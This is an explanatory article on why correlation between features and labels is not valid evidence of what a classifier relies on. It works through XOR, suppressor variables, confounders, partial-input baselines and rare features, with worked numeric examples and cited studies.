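# Is correlation between features and labels valid evidence for what a classifier uses?

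## What does it mean to say that a classifier uses a feature?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam". Developers usually build one from training data, which consists of examples with a recorded class, called a label. A learning algorithm searches for a function that reproduces these labels and, ideally, also classifies new inputs correctly. A feature is any measurable property of an input, such as a word, a pixel region or a column in a table. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that predicts how critical-care patients will fare. Age and existing illnesses are features, and the outcome, such as death, is the label.

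Once such a program works, people want to know which features it uses, and the data are the easiest place to look. But even if older patients in the records died more often, the network may not use age, and it may use a feature that doesn't correlate with death. To explain why, we need to distinguish the several meanings of "correlation" and of "uses".

### Association and correlation

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of "correlation". In the broad sense, it is any observed relationship between two variables, which is usually called association. In the narrow sense, it is a particular measure, usually Pearson's coefficient, which captures only the straight-line part of the relationship. Two variables have no association (they are independent) when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities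 of the other unchanged.

Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. Let $D$ be the deviation of a patient's temperature from normal, and suppose that −2, 0 and +2 degrees are equally common. Let the label $Y$ be 1 ("ill") at either extreme and 0 in the middle. The covariance, which is the numerator of Pearson's coefficient, comes to

$$E[DY]-E[D]\,E[Y]=\frac{(-2)(1)+(0)(0)+(2)(1)}{3}-0\cdot\frac{2}{3}=0.$$

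The fevers and the chills cancel out, so the correlation is zero even though temperature completely determines the label. Measures that compare ranks also miss this kind of relationship. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding predictive patterns in DNA and RNA sequences, scores a feature's association with a two-class label as $2\times AUC-1$, where AUC is the chance that a random positive example has a higher value than a random negative one. Here half the ill patients have higher temperatures than the healthy ones and half have lower, so AUC is 0.5 and the score is again zero. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) adopts mutual information, which is zero only when the feature and the label are independent. In this example it is about 0.92 bits, equal to the label's total uncertainty.

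### Four quantities that go by the name of "use"

Someone who says that a classifier uses a feature may have any of four measurements in mind.

The association between a feature and a label is a property of the data, so anybody can compute it before a classifier exists. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high when the word is present. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report this figure in *UNMASK* and add that it does not show whether a language model trained on MNLI relies on the word.

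Another is the association between the feature and the classifier's output. Measuring this one requires a trained model, but still involves only observation, not intervention. König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, describe a model that computes its prediction from zip code and job experience. Ethnicity is associated with zip code, and therefore with the prediction, yet the model never receives ethnicity as an input. Fairness researchers call the absence of this kind of association demographic parity. It is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't describe what enters the calculation. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, notes that race or gender may itself correlate with the outcome a model is supposed to predict, so even a sound model can show some association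 with them, and it is hard to say in advance how much is too much. Coston proposes testing whether the model predicts permissible outcomes better than it predicts the forbidden attribute. In an admissions example, the test established this for gender but failed to establish it for race.

The third candidate is reliance, which means that the output changes when somebody changes the feature and holds the rest of the input fixed. A classifier $f$ relies on feature $j$ if $f(x)\neq f(x')$ for some inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in feature $j$. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tested for this in a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Some reviewers write their score into the text ("6/10"). On 100 reviews containing scores, deleting the score flipped 9% of the predictions, and replacing it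 with ten minus the score flipped 34%. When the researchers wrote a 1 into every positive review and a 10 into every negative one, 38% flipped. The classifier relied on the scores, but a single figure for reliance would not show that its strength depends on what the scores are changed to.

Finally, a classifier can be said to use a feature if accuracy drops when the feature is removed. People often confuse two ways of measuring this drop. One is to keep the trained classifier and shuffle the feature's values among the examples, so that they no longer carry information. The other is to train a new classifier without the feature and compare its accuracy with the original's. Shuffling tests the original classifier, while retraining measures how much the feature helps a learner that has all the other features.

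A very small example distinguishes all of these. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers two yes/no features that always have the same value, each value half the time, and the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. Here we also assume that the label always equals that shared value.

| | Feature $x_1$ | Feature $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the label | perfect | perfect |
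| Association with the output | perfect | perfect |
| Output when the feature alone changes | always flips | never flips |
| Accuracy after shuffling the feature | falls from 100% to 50% | stays at 100% |
| Accuracy after retraining without it | stays at 100% | stays at 100% |

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$ would fit the same data equally well. It would swap the two columns in the rows on changing and shuffling, and leave the other rows unchanged. We can't tell the two functions apart from the data or from their outputs on it, because they differ only on inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ disagree, and the dataset has none. The same holds on a larger scale, as Bell and Wang remark that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

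The association between a feature and a label is a property of the dataset, not of a classifier. Every classifier that learns from that dataset shares it, whatever else it learned. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten surface patterns with a firm statistical link to a label in MNLI, had a language model edit each pattern out of sentences while preserving the meaning, and measured how the predictions of two standard text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six, although the ten associations were the same for both. The edits can't hold every other property of a sentence fixed, as the definition of reliance requires, and they often remove several patterns together, so the measured effects are upper bounds for any single pattern. The counts of nine and six are therefore, if anything, too high.

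Of the four quantities, reliance best fits the ordinary meaning of "use", because it concerns only the trained function. However, Haufe and colleagues question the phrase "using a feature" itself, because a model may need a feature only to cancel out noise in another one. Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation should mention such a feature at all.

### Changing the input and changing the world

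Reliance on a feature concerns input interventions, which change that feature in the trained model's input and leave the other features unchanged. A world intervention changes the thing the feature measures, which may change other features too.

*Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) uses the example of a loan application that lists income, rent and savings. Typing a higher income into the form is an input intervention, which leaves rent and savings unchanged. A real pay rise is a world intervention, and a year later the applicant may have moved to a more expensive flat and saved more. If a bank's classifier looks only at savings, editing the income field does not change its decision, but the pay rise may well turn a refusal into an approval. Income therefore affects the applicant's chances even though the classifier does not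 use it, and people who argue about such a model are often each defending one of these two claims.

Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for an object's true features and the algorithm's inputs to avoid confusing them, even though the two normally have the same values. This distinction makes it possible to work out an input's effect on the algorithm's output without knowing how income and savings influence each other. Whether the applicant will repay is a separate question. Some advice tools search for input changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, but Haufe and colleagues warn that such changes may not affect the outcome the model predicts, just as treating a symptom may not cure the disease.

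### Confounders and colliders

Associations between features and labels come about in several ways, and two arrangements of three variables cause most of the trouble.

In the first diagram, one variable at the top has an arrow down to each of two others, with no arrow between those two. The top variable is a confounder, or common cause. Bell and Wang give the example of the phase of the moon, which drives both the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and brightness rise and fall together, so one could predict either from the other quite well, though neither affects the other. Bell and Wang also recount a study of pneumonia detection at three American hospitals, in which heatmaps of the model's activity highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, and pneumonia was more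 common at some hospitals than at others. The hospital is the common cause, so the token carries information about the label even though moving it would not affect whether a patient has pneumonia.

If both arrows are reversed, two separate causes point into one common effect, and the variable in the middle is a collider. Suppose, roughly as in an example from Haufe and colleagues, that a disease and age both raise blood pressure, and that the disease is equally common in young and old people. Age then doesn't help predict the disease across the whole population, but it does among people with the same high reading. An eighty-year-old's reading may be due to age, while in a thirty-year-old the disease is the more likely explanation. Once the value of a collider is known, its causes become associated. A classifier that has access to blood pressure can therefore predict the disease better by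 also using age, and statisticians call a feature like age a suppressor.

A confounder makes a feature associated with the label for reasons unrelated to what the label means. Conditioning on a collider can also make a feature informative about the label, even if that feature is not associated with the label by itself.

### Who draws the inference

In lending, the law gives people a reason to ask what a model uses. US anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate impact, where a neutral-looking process produces unequal outcomes, from disparate treatment, where the lender bases decisions on a protected attribute such as race or sex. Deleting the race column does not rule out disparate treatment, because other columns can stand in for race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank's system that never receives skin colour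 but predicts defaults from postcode, which correlates with racial origin. Reviewers therefore look for such stand-ins, or proxies, and Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that policymakers may expect them to find and remove the strong ones. This search relies largely on correlation. Sharma (2026), who works at a lending company, says in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that institutions look for variables that correlate highly with a protected group and often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables." A variable's place on the red list does not show whether a given model uses it, though the list may still be a sensible precaution.

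Doctors and hospitals face this question with diagnostic models. Patients with more fluid around the lungs are less mobile, so radiographers more often image them lying down, and the angle of the image becomes associated with the diagnosis. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out that test accuracy cannot reveal that a model relies on the angle if the test images share the same bias. Chest drains, which treat a collapsed lung, raise a similar concern. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), patients were grouped by whether they had a drain, and a classifier for collapsed lung was overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

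Machine-learning researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions the classifier is meant for. The standard example is a model that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. Many searches for shortcuts start from dataset statistics, which are easy to compute, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues object that methods of this kind cannot show whether a model uses the features they find.

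All these people can make two mistakes. The first is to infer that the classifier uses a feature because the feature is associated with the label. An auditor who does this may remove a harmless column and make the classifier less accurate, or a hospital may reject a model because of a chest drain that the model doesn't use. The second is to infer that the classifier doesn't use a feature because the feature's correlation with the label is close to zero. This mistake attracts less attention, perhaps because people who make it stop investigating the feature.

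## How can a feature that is uncorrelated with the label decide the classification?

A feature that is uninformative about the label by itself can still change how a classifier should use another feature. One way is interaction, where the value of one feature determines what another feature's value implies about the label. Another is suppression, where one feature records the noise in another, so a classifier can subtract it. Neither mechanism requires the feature to be associated with the label, so replacing Pearson's coefficient with a more sensitive measure, such as mutual information, doesn't help detect such features.

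### Exclusive or

Many staircases have one lamp and two switches, one on each floor. Suppose the lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. But if the upstairs switch is up as often as it is down, someone who sees only the downstairs switch can't tell whether the lamp is on.

Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR, and write it as $x_1\oplus x_2$. As a classification problem it has four possible inputs:

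| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common, the label is 1 in half of the rows where $x_1=0$ and in half of the rows where $x_1=1$, so $x_1$ and the label are independent. Their mutual information is therefore zero, unlike in the example of fevers and chills, where the correlation was zero but the mutual information was 0.92 bits. The feature $x_2$ is also independent of the label, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ together determine it.

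A classifier that labels all four rows correctly changes its output whenever either bit changes alone, so it relies on both bits. Correlating each bit with the classifier's outputs instead of the labels doesn't reveal this, because the outputs and the labels are identical.

The association is exactly zero only because the inputs are balanced. If $x_2$ were 1 in 60% of the examples, the label would be 1 in 60% of the cases where $x_1=0$ and in 40% of the cases where $x_1=1$. Collected data are rarely balanced, so an exact zero is unlikely. But a small association can mislead almost as badly. Someone who saw these percentages might conclude that $x_1$ plays a modest part in the classification, even though changing it flips the output every time.

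Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give a version with continuous features. They place four clouds of points on the corners of a square and label them according to the XOR table. Along either axis, the two classes overlap completely. In the plane they are easy to separate, although no single straight line separates them. Ranking features one at a time and discarding those with low scores before training a classifier would therefore discard both features.

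Guyon and Elisseeff suggest adding products of features to the data when an analyst suspects that features depend on one another. This works for XOR. If we write the bits as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the product $x_1x_2$ is −1 whenever the label is 1 and +1 whenever it is 0, so the new column has a correlation of −1 with the label. But the analyst has to know which features to multiply. Ten features already have 45 products of two and 1,013 products of two or more, and with a few hundred features nobody can check all the products.

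### What makes a feature relevant?

*Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) used an extended XOR, called "correlated XOR", to test the definitions of a "relevant" feature then in use. The example has five yes/no features, and the label is $X_1\oplus X_2$. The feature $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, and $X_5$ is always the opposite of $X_3$. This leaves eight possible inputs, all equally likely.

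It's fairly clear what a good definition should say about this case. $X_1$ is indispensable. A classifier also needs either $X_2$ or $X_4$, but not both, since each reveals the other. $X_3$ and $X_5$ have nothing to do with the label. None of the four definitions gives this answer:

| A feature is relevant if... | Relevant features in correlated XOR |
|---|---|
| it appears in every Boolean formula that expresses the label | $X_1$ |
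| its value changes the probability of the label | none |
| its value changes the joint probability of the label and the other features | all five |
| its value changes the probability of the label when all the other features are already known | $X_1$ |

The second row is the ordinary test of association, and it fails for the same reason as in plain XOR. The definition in the third row is too generous. Learning the value of $X_3$ rules out four of the eight possible inputs, which counts as a change in the joint probability even though it has no bearing on the label. The definitions in the first and last rows are too strict because they exclude $X_2$ and $X_4$ on the grounds that each could replace the other.

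John and colleagues concluded that relevance comes in two degrees. Let $S_i$ be all the features except $X_i$. The feature $X_i$ is *strongly relevant* if, for some values that can occur together,

$$p(Y=y\mid X_i=x_i,\,S_i=s_i)\neq p(Y=y\mid S_i=s_i).$$

A feature is *weakly relevant* (the last row of the table) if it is not strongly relevant but the same inequality holds when $S_i$ is replaced by some smaller set of other features, $S_i'$. In correlated XOR, $X_2$ adds no information about the label once all the other features are known, because $X_4$ is its opposite, but it adds a great deal to $X_1$ alone. $X_2$ is therefore weakly relevant, and so is $X_4$. $X_1$ is strongly relevant, and the other two features are irrelevant.

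These are still properties of the data, but they support a conclusion about classifiers that correlation doesn't. If two of the eight inputs differ only in $X_1$, their labels differ, so any classifier that gets both right must rely on $X_1$. The argument works whenever the features determine the label without error, the feature is strongly relevant and the classifier is always correct. The conclusion is weaker for weakly relevant features. A perfect classifier must rely on $X_2$ or $X_4$, and perhaps on both, but we can only tell which by examining the classifier.

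Classifiers trained on real data are not perfect, and they can use features that are irrelevant to the label. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, give an example with a feature that is irrelevant under all these definitions because its value is always 1. Their classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose we want it to detect blood pressure readings above 140. It can do this with a weight of 1 on the reading and −140 on the constant feature. Without the constant, the total has the same sign for every patient because readings are always positive, so every patient gets the same result. The constant can't correlate with anything, but its weight sets the threshold for every decision. Most software builds this constant into the model, so users rarely have to think of it as a feature.

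### The parity experiment

Parity extends XOR to more bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. With five balanced, independent bits, no single bit is associated with the label, and neither is any combination of up to four, but all five together determine it.

John and colleagues built a dataset of ten random bits, in which the label was the parity of five bits and the other five were noise. They trained ID3 on 100 examples and tested it on all 1,024 possible inputs. ID3 builds a decision tree, a sequence of splits on one feature at a time, and at each step it picks the feature that best separates the labels on its own. With parity, no bit is associated with the label until the tree has already split on four of the five relevant bits. Until then, chance patterns in the 100 examples determine the choice. The resulting tree was wrong on 50% of the test inputs,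 no better than guessing.

The researchers then tried backward elimination, which starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal most improves accuracy, or least reduces it. To estimate accuracy, they split the training examples into 25 parts, trained on 24, tested on the remaining one, and averaged the results over the 25 choices of test part. They did not use the test inputs to select features. After backward elimination, the error fell from 50% to 0%.

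Removing the noise helped because it left the tree fewer combinations to learn. Ten bits have 1,024 combinations, and 100 examples cover fewer than a tenth of them. The five relevant bits have only 32, which leaves about three examples for each. The opposite procedure, forward selection, starts with no features and adds the most helpful one at each step. It doesn't work well here because adding relevant bits brings no improvement until all five are included. John and colleagues found a significant improvement in accuracy only with backward elimination, on this dataset and on one called CorrAL, where a feature that does correlate with the label misleads the tree.

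The same data and learning algorithm produced two very different classifiers. A tree that splits on noise bits relies on them even though they are irrelevant to the label, while the final tree had to rely on all five parity bits to reach zero error. In both cases, the correlations between the ten bits and the label would not have distinguished the useful bits from the useless ones. But the experiment used artificial data and one kind of decision tree, so it does not tell us how often features interact in practice without individually correlating with the label. Parity is an extreme case, and in most real interactions the individual features probably have some correlation with the label.

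### Suppression

Even a classifier that only adds and subtracts features, and so cannot compute XOR, can depend on a feature that is uncorrelated with the label. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a recording of brain activity with two channels. The first channel contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier gives the channels weights of 1 and −1. Although the second channel contains none of the signal, the classifier needs it to remove the disturbance that would otherwise obscure the signal.

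Real noise is seldom recorded so perfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general case, in which

$$X_1=Y+N_1,\qquad X_2=N_2.$$

The label $Y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The noise terms $N_1$ and $N_2$ are jointly normal with mean zero and do not depend on the label. In one setting, $N_1$ has a variance of 0.8, $N_2$ has a variance of 0.5, and the correlation between them is 0.8. We can use these values to calculate how well a classifier can do.

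With feature 1 alone, the best rule is to predict +1 if $X_1$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The rule is wrong when noise pushes $X_1$ more than 1 unit in the wrong direction. The standard deviation of the noise is $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.894$, so 1 unit is about 1.12 standard deviations, and the rule is right about 87% of the time.

Feature 2 alone has the same distribution in both classes. No rule based on it can do better than 50%.

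With both features, the classifier can estimate the noise in feature 1 from the noise in feature 2. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two noise terms and $c$ is their correlation, the best estimate of $N_1$ is $N_2$ multiplied by

$$k=\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}=\frac{0.8\times\sqrt{0.8}}{\sqrt{0.5}}\approx1.012.$$

Subtracting this estimate from feature 1 leaves

$$X_1-kX_2=Y+(N_1-kN_2).$$

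The remaining noise has variance $s_1^2(1-c^2)=0.8\times0.36=0.288$, or a standard deviation of about 0.537. One unit is now 1.86 standard deviations, so accuracy rises to about 97%. Wilming and colleagues show that no classifier using these two features can do better than this linear rule. The rule's weights, 1 and −1.012, are nearly equal in size, although only one of the features is associated with the label.

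When $X_1$ is exactly 0, the evidence from feature 1 is evenly balanced between the labels, so feature 2 decides the classification. If $X_2$ is then 0.5, the noise in feature 1 was probably positive too, so the label is probably −1, and the chance of +1 is only about 3%. If $X_2$ is −0.5, the chance of +1 is about 97%. Feature 1 is a collider, meaning that the label and the noise both affect it, so knowing its value makes feature 2 informative about the label.

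Feature 2 helps more when the two noises are more strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the best accuracy would be about 90%, only three percentage points higher than with feature 1 alone. With no correlation, feature 2 would be useless and its best weight would be zero.

### Why the classifier's outputs hide a suppressor

Someone who finds no correlation between feature 2 and the label might next compare feature 2 with the classifier's predictions. This seems more sensible, because the predictions at least come from the classifier in question. But this correlation is zero as well. The covariance between the classifier's score and feature 2 is

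$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1-kX_2,\;X_2)=c\,s_1s_2-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2=0.$$

The subtraction removes the part of feature 1 that varies with feature 2, so what remains is uncorrelated with feature 2. Because the noise is normally distributed, the score and feature 2 are also independent, so no other measure of association would find a relationship.

We can show that the classifier uses $X_2$ by intervening on the input. Suppose $X_1=0.5$ and $X_2=0$. The score is 0.5, so the classifier predicts +1. If we change $X_2$ to 1 and keep $X_1$ fixed, the score drops to about −0.51 and the prediction changes to −1.

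Analysts inspect models with two kinds of plot that give different results for feature 2. An M-plot groups the examples by their actual value of a feature and shows the average output in each group. Wilming and colleagues derive that the M-plot for feature 2 is a flat line at zero, because examples with a high $X_2$ also tend to have a high $X_1$, and the two contributions cancel. A partial dependence plot sets the feature to a chosen value in every example, keeps the other features as they were and averages the outputs. For feature 2 it shows a sloping line. Both plots are correct, but only the partial dependence plot shows how the function responds to feature 2 itself, because the M-plot also includes the effect of features that vary with it in the data.

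Measuring the drop in accuracy also reveals the suppressor. The table below shows the same measurements as in the example of two identical features, this time for one bit of XOR and for feature 2, assuming the best possible classifier in each case.

| | One bit of XOR | Feature 2 in the noise example |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the label | none | none |
| Association with the output | none | none |
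| Output when the feature alone changes | always flips | score always changes, class sometimes flips |
| Accuracy after shuffling the feature | falls from 100% to 50% | falls from 97% to 81% |
| Accuracy after retraining without it | falls from 100% to 50% | falls from 97% to 87% |

Shuffling feature 2 hurts the classifier's performance more than retraining without it. A classifier retrained without feature 2 no longer subtracts a noise estimate. After shuffling, the original classifier still subtracts one, but the estimate comes from a different example, so the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it.

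Changing a feature in the world can affect a classifier's output differently from changing it in the classifier's input. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues consider an even simpler case, $X_1=Y-X_2$, in which the best classifier adds the two features and recovers $Y$ exactly. If someone raised $X_2$ by 1 in the world, $X_1$ would fall by 1 and the sum would stay the same. Raising $X_2$ by 1 in the classifier's input, with $X_1$ left alone, raises the sum by 1. They give this as a reason to doubt that the classifier "uses" $X_2$, since its output doesn't depend on $X_2$ under the conditions that produced the data. The classifier does rely on $X_2$ if reliance is defined as a response to input interventions. Their point is still fair, because a person who hears that a model "uses" a feature may assume that changing the feature in the world would change the result.

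### Large weights and ordinary examples

A feature can have a large weight even if it carries no information about the label on its own. In their 2013 neuroimaging paper, Haufe and colleagues constructed a case in which the optimal classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. In their sample, the informative channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the weighted combination of the two channels reached 0.92. The uninformative channel had a correlation of 0.04, which is chance variation around a true value of zero. Its large weight follows from the formula for $k$. If the noise in the second channel is on a smaller scale than the noise in the first, the classifier must multiply the second channel by a larger number before subtracting it. Changing the units in which a feature is measured therefore changes its weight. The weight shows that the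 classifier responds to the channel, but not that the channel contains the signal, so a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. Many explanation methods also give suppressors high importance scores.

In the earlier example of age and blood pressure, an input intervention would also reveal that the classifier uses the suppressor, age. Suppose a healthy reading is about 120 at age thirty and 140 at eighty, and the disease adds 20 points. A classifier that knows the patient's age can compare a reading of 140 with the normal value for that age, so replacing "80" with "30" in the record would change the diagnosis from healthy to diseased. An auditor who had checked only the correlation between age and disease would have found none, and might have concluded that the model doesn't use age.

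In another example from the 2013 paper, a classifier may detect the brain's response to a stimulus by comparing activity after the stimulus with activity before it. The earlier activity can't contain the response, but it serves as a baseline to subtract. Haufe and colleagues (2026) write that in photographs, lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the subject could act as suppressors. For instance, a model that sorts photographs of cats and dogs might need to correct for brightness, even if cats and dogs appear in equally bright pictures.

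### Horst, Conger and Simpson

Psychologists call such a feature a suppressor variable, which Paul Horst described in 1941. His best-known example is the selection of pilots during the Second World War. Written tests of mechanical, numerical and spatial ability predicted who would succeed in training. Verbal ability hardly predicted success, but it raised scores on the written tests. Adding a verbal test with a negative weight improved the prediction, because it corrected for candidates who had scored well mainly by being good readers.

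In 1974 Anthony Conger broadened the definition of a suppressor to any variable that increases the regression weight of another variable, or set of variables, when it enters the equation, even if it correlates with the outcome. In *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, Nickerson and Brown (2019) call Horst's original kind "classical suppression" and give a numerical example. One predictor has a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, another has a correlation of zero, and the correlation between the predictors is 0.60. When all variables are standardized, the best linear prediction gives the predictors weights of 0.69 and −0.41, respectively. Together they explain about 30% of the outcome's variance, compared with about 19% for the first predictor alone.

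If the second predictor's correlation with the outcome is 0.10 instead of zero, its weight is −0.26. Nickerson and Brown call this "negative suppression". The predictor tends to be higher when the outcome is higher, yet raising it alone lowers the model's prediction. A correlation can therefore be misleading about both the direction and the strength of a feature's effect on a model.

Nickerson and Brown also connect classical suppression with a table that the statistician Edward Simpson published in 1951. In Simpson's hypothetical medical data, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones died, so treatment had no association with survival. But among the men, 38% of treated patients died, against 43% of untreated ones, and among the women, 56% died, against 60%. The treatment seemed useless overall because a larger share of the treated patients were women, who had a higher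 death rate in these data. People usually reserve the name "Simpson's paradox" for associations that reverse when the data are split into groups, but in Simpson's own example, splitting the data reveals an association where there was none overall.

The example also shows a small difference between two definitions of relevance. Under the definition of John and colleagues, treatment is strongly relevant because it changes the probability of death for a patient of known sex. But a classifier that predicts the more likely outcome would predict survival for every man and death for every woman, with or without information about treatment. Kohavi and John restate the definition, calling a feature strongly relevant if an optimal classifier performs worse without it. If performance means accuracy, treatment does not meet this definition. So whether a feature like this "decides" anything depends on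 whether the classifier reports a probability or only a class.

### Code words in language data

Researchers often look for suspicious patterns in language data with a partial-input baseline. They keep only one part of each input in both the training and the test examples, train a new model from scratch on that part and measure its accuracy. The technique is common for datasets of sentence pairs like MNLI, in which the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. A model given only the hypothesis shouldn't be able to predict how the two are related. If its accuracy is well above chance, the hypotheses contain clues unrelated to the intended task, such as words that their writers favoured when contradicting a premise.

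A partial-input baseline, which is a model trained on only part of each input, is informative when it succeeds, but researchers have also drawn conclusions when it fails. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, note that others had used low baseline scores as evidence that a dataset was well constructed or difficult. This is like inferring that a classifier doesn't use a feature because the feature has zero correlation with the label, except that the feature is now half of the input and is tested with a trained model instead of a correlation coefficient.

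To show what can go wrong, Feng and colleagues designed altered versions of SNLI, an older dataset with the same format as MNLI. In one version, they made three copies of each example, labeled them "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis), "neutral" and "contradiction", and replaced the premise in each copy with that copy's label. A model given only the hypothesis can't do better than chance, because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model given the whole input can get the label from the premise. This dataset would pass a hypothesis-only test, though a premise-only test would reveal the problem.

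Their other version defeats both tests. They put one of three code words, A, C or E, into the premise and one of three others, B, D or F, into the hypothesis. Each combination stands for a label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
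| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, a single code word leaves all three labels equally likely, just as a single input bit in XOR leaves both outputs equally likely. In the most extreme form of the dataset, the training and test sets contain only these nine combinations. By construction, a model given only one half of the input is right a third of the time, while a model given both halves can classify every example correctly by learning the nine combinations. When the code words are mixed into real sentences, a partial-input model can still benefit from other clues in its half, but not from the code word.

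Feng and colleagues also looked for something similar in the original SNLI data, using BERT. The model reached 88.28% accuracy with the full input and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%. With that noun, the model solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers had been calling "hard". One of these has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, but with the word "camera" added, it correctly predicted contradiction. The most similar training examples included several where a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis.

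This evidence is weaker than the code-word example. Feng and colleagues did not report how well the nouns predict the label by themselves, so some of the gain might come from ordinary associations instead of combinations of words. "Camera" is also arguably a reasonable clue, since people tend to smile at cameras, though it is a poor substitute for reading the premise. And the gain comes from a model that Feng and colleagues trained specially on the shortened inputs. The model that received the full premise had the word "smiling" in its input and may not have needed "camera". Testing this would require replacing "camera" in the full-premise model's input and checking whether the prediction changed.

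## How can rare or individually weak features decide classifications?

The individual bits in XOR and the suppressors have no association with the label. More often, a feature has some association, but its correlation coefficient is so small that an analyst dismisses it. A coefficient near zero may mean that the feature is uninformative wherever it occurs, or that it is very informative but seldom occurs. Even when each feature is only slightly informative, a classifier can combine hundreds of them and be right nearly every time.

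### Why rarity shrinks a correlation

Suppose that one film review in a thousand contains the word "unwatchable", that all of these reviews are negative, and that half of all reviews are negative. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that contain a feature, $q$ the share of all inputs with label 1 (here, "negative"), and $r$ the share with label 1 among the inputs that contain the feature. The covariance between the feature $X$ and the label $Y$ is

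$$P(X=1,\,Y=1)-pq=pr-pq=p(r-q).$$

Dividing by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, gives the correlation:

$$\mathrm{corr}(X,Y)=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\times\frac{r-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The first factor depends only on how common the feature is, and the second on how much the feature changes the chance of the label. For "unwatchable", $p=0.001$, $q=0.5$ and $r=1$, so the first factor is about 0.03 and the second is 1. The correlation is therefore about 0.03, and squaring it shows that the word explains 0.1% of the label's variance. Yet every review that contains the word is negative. A word that appears in half of all reviews would have the same correlation if 51.6% of the reviews containing it were negative.

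Mutual information doesn't help, because it is also an average over the dataset. Here it is about 0.001 bits, out of the one bit needed to know the label.

A linear classifier may still give the rare word a large weight. The least-squares slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the feature, which is $(r-q)/(1-p)$, or 0.5005 in this example. If the word were ten times rarer, the correlation would fall to about 0.01, but the slope would stay near 0.5. The weight is multiplied by zero in every review without the word, so a learning algorithm can adjust it to fit the few reviews that have the word with almost no effect on how well it fits the others.

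### How many occurrences does a test need?

Ranking features by the share $r$ instead avoids this dilution, but $r$ is often 1 by chance when a feature occurs only a few times. If the labels are balanced, an uninformative word that appears three times has the same label each time with probability 1/4. Among 4,000 such words, about 1,000 would look like perfect predictors.

The usual protection is a significance test with a correction for the number of features tested. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by that number. With 20,000 candidate words and an overall rate of 5%, each word has to reach a p-value of 0.0000025. If a word appears $n$ times, always with the same label, the exact two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of

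$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

This is 0.0000038 for 19 occurrences and 0.0000019 for 20, so the word must occur at least 20 times to be detected. One exception raises the minimum to 25 occurrences, and three raise it to 33. In a collection of 10,000 reviews, "unwatchable" would appear about ten times, so the test would miss it even though the word always appears with the same label. Researchers who screen language datasets word by word face the same limit.

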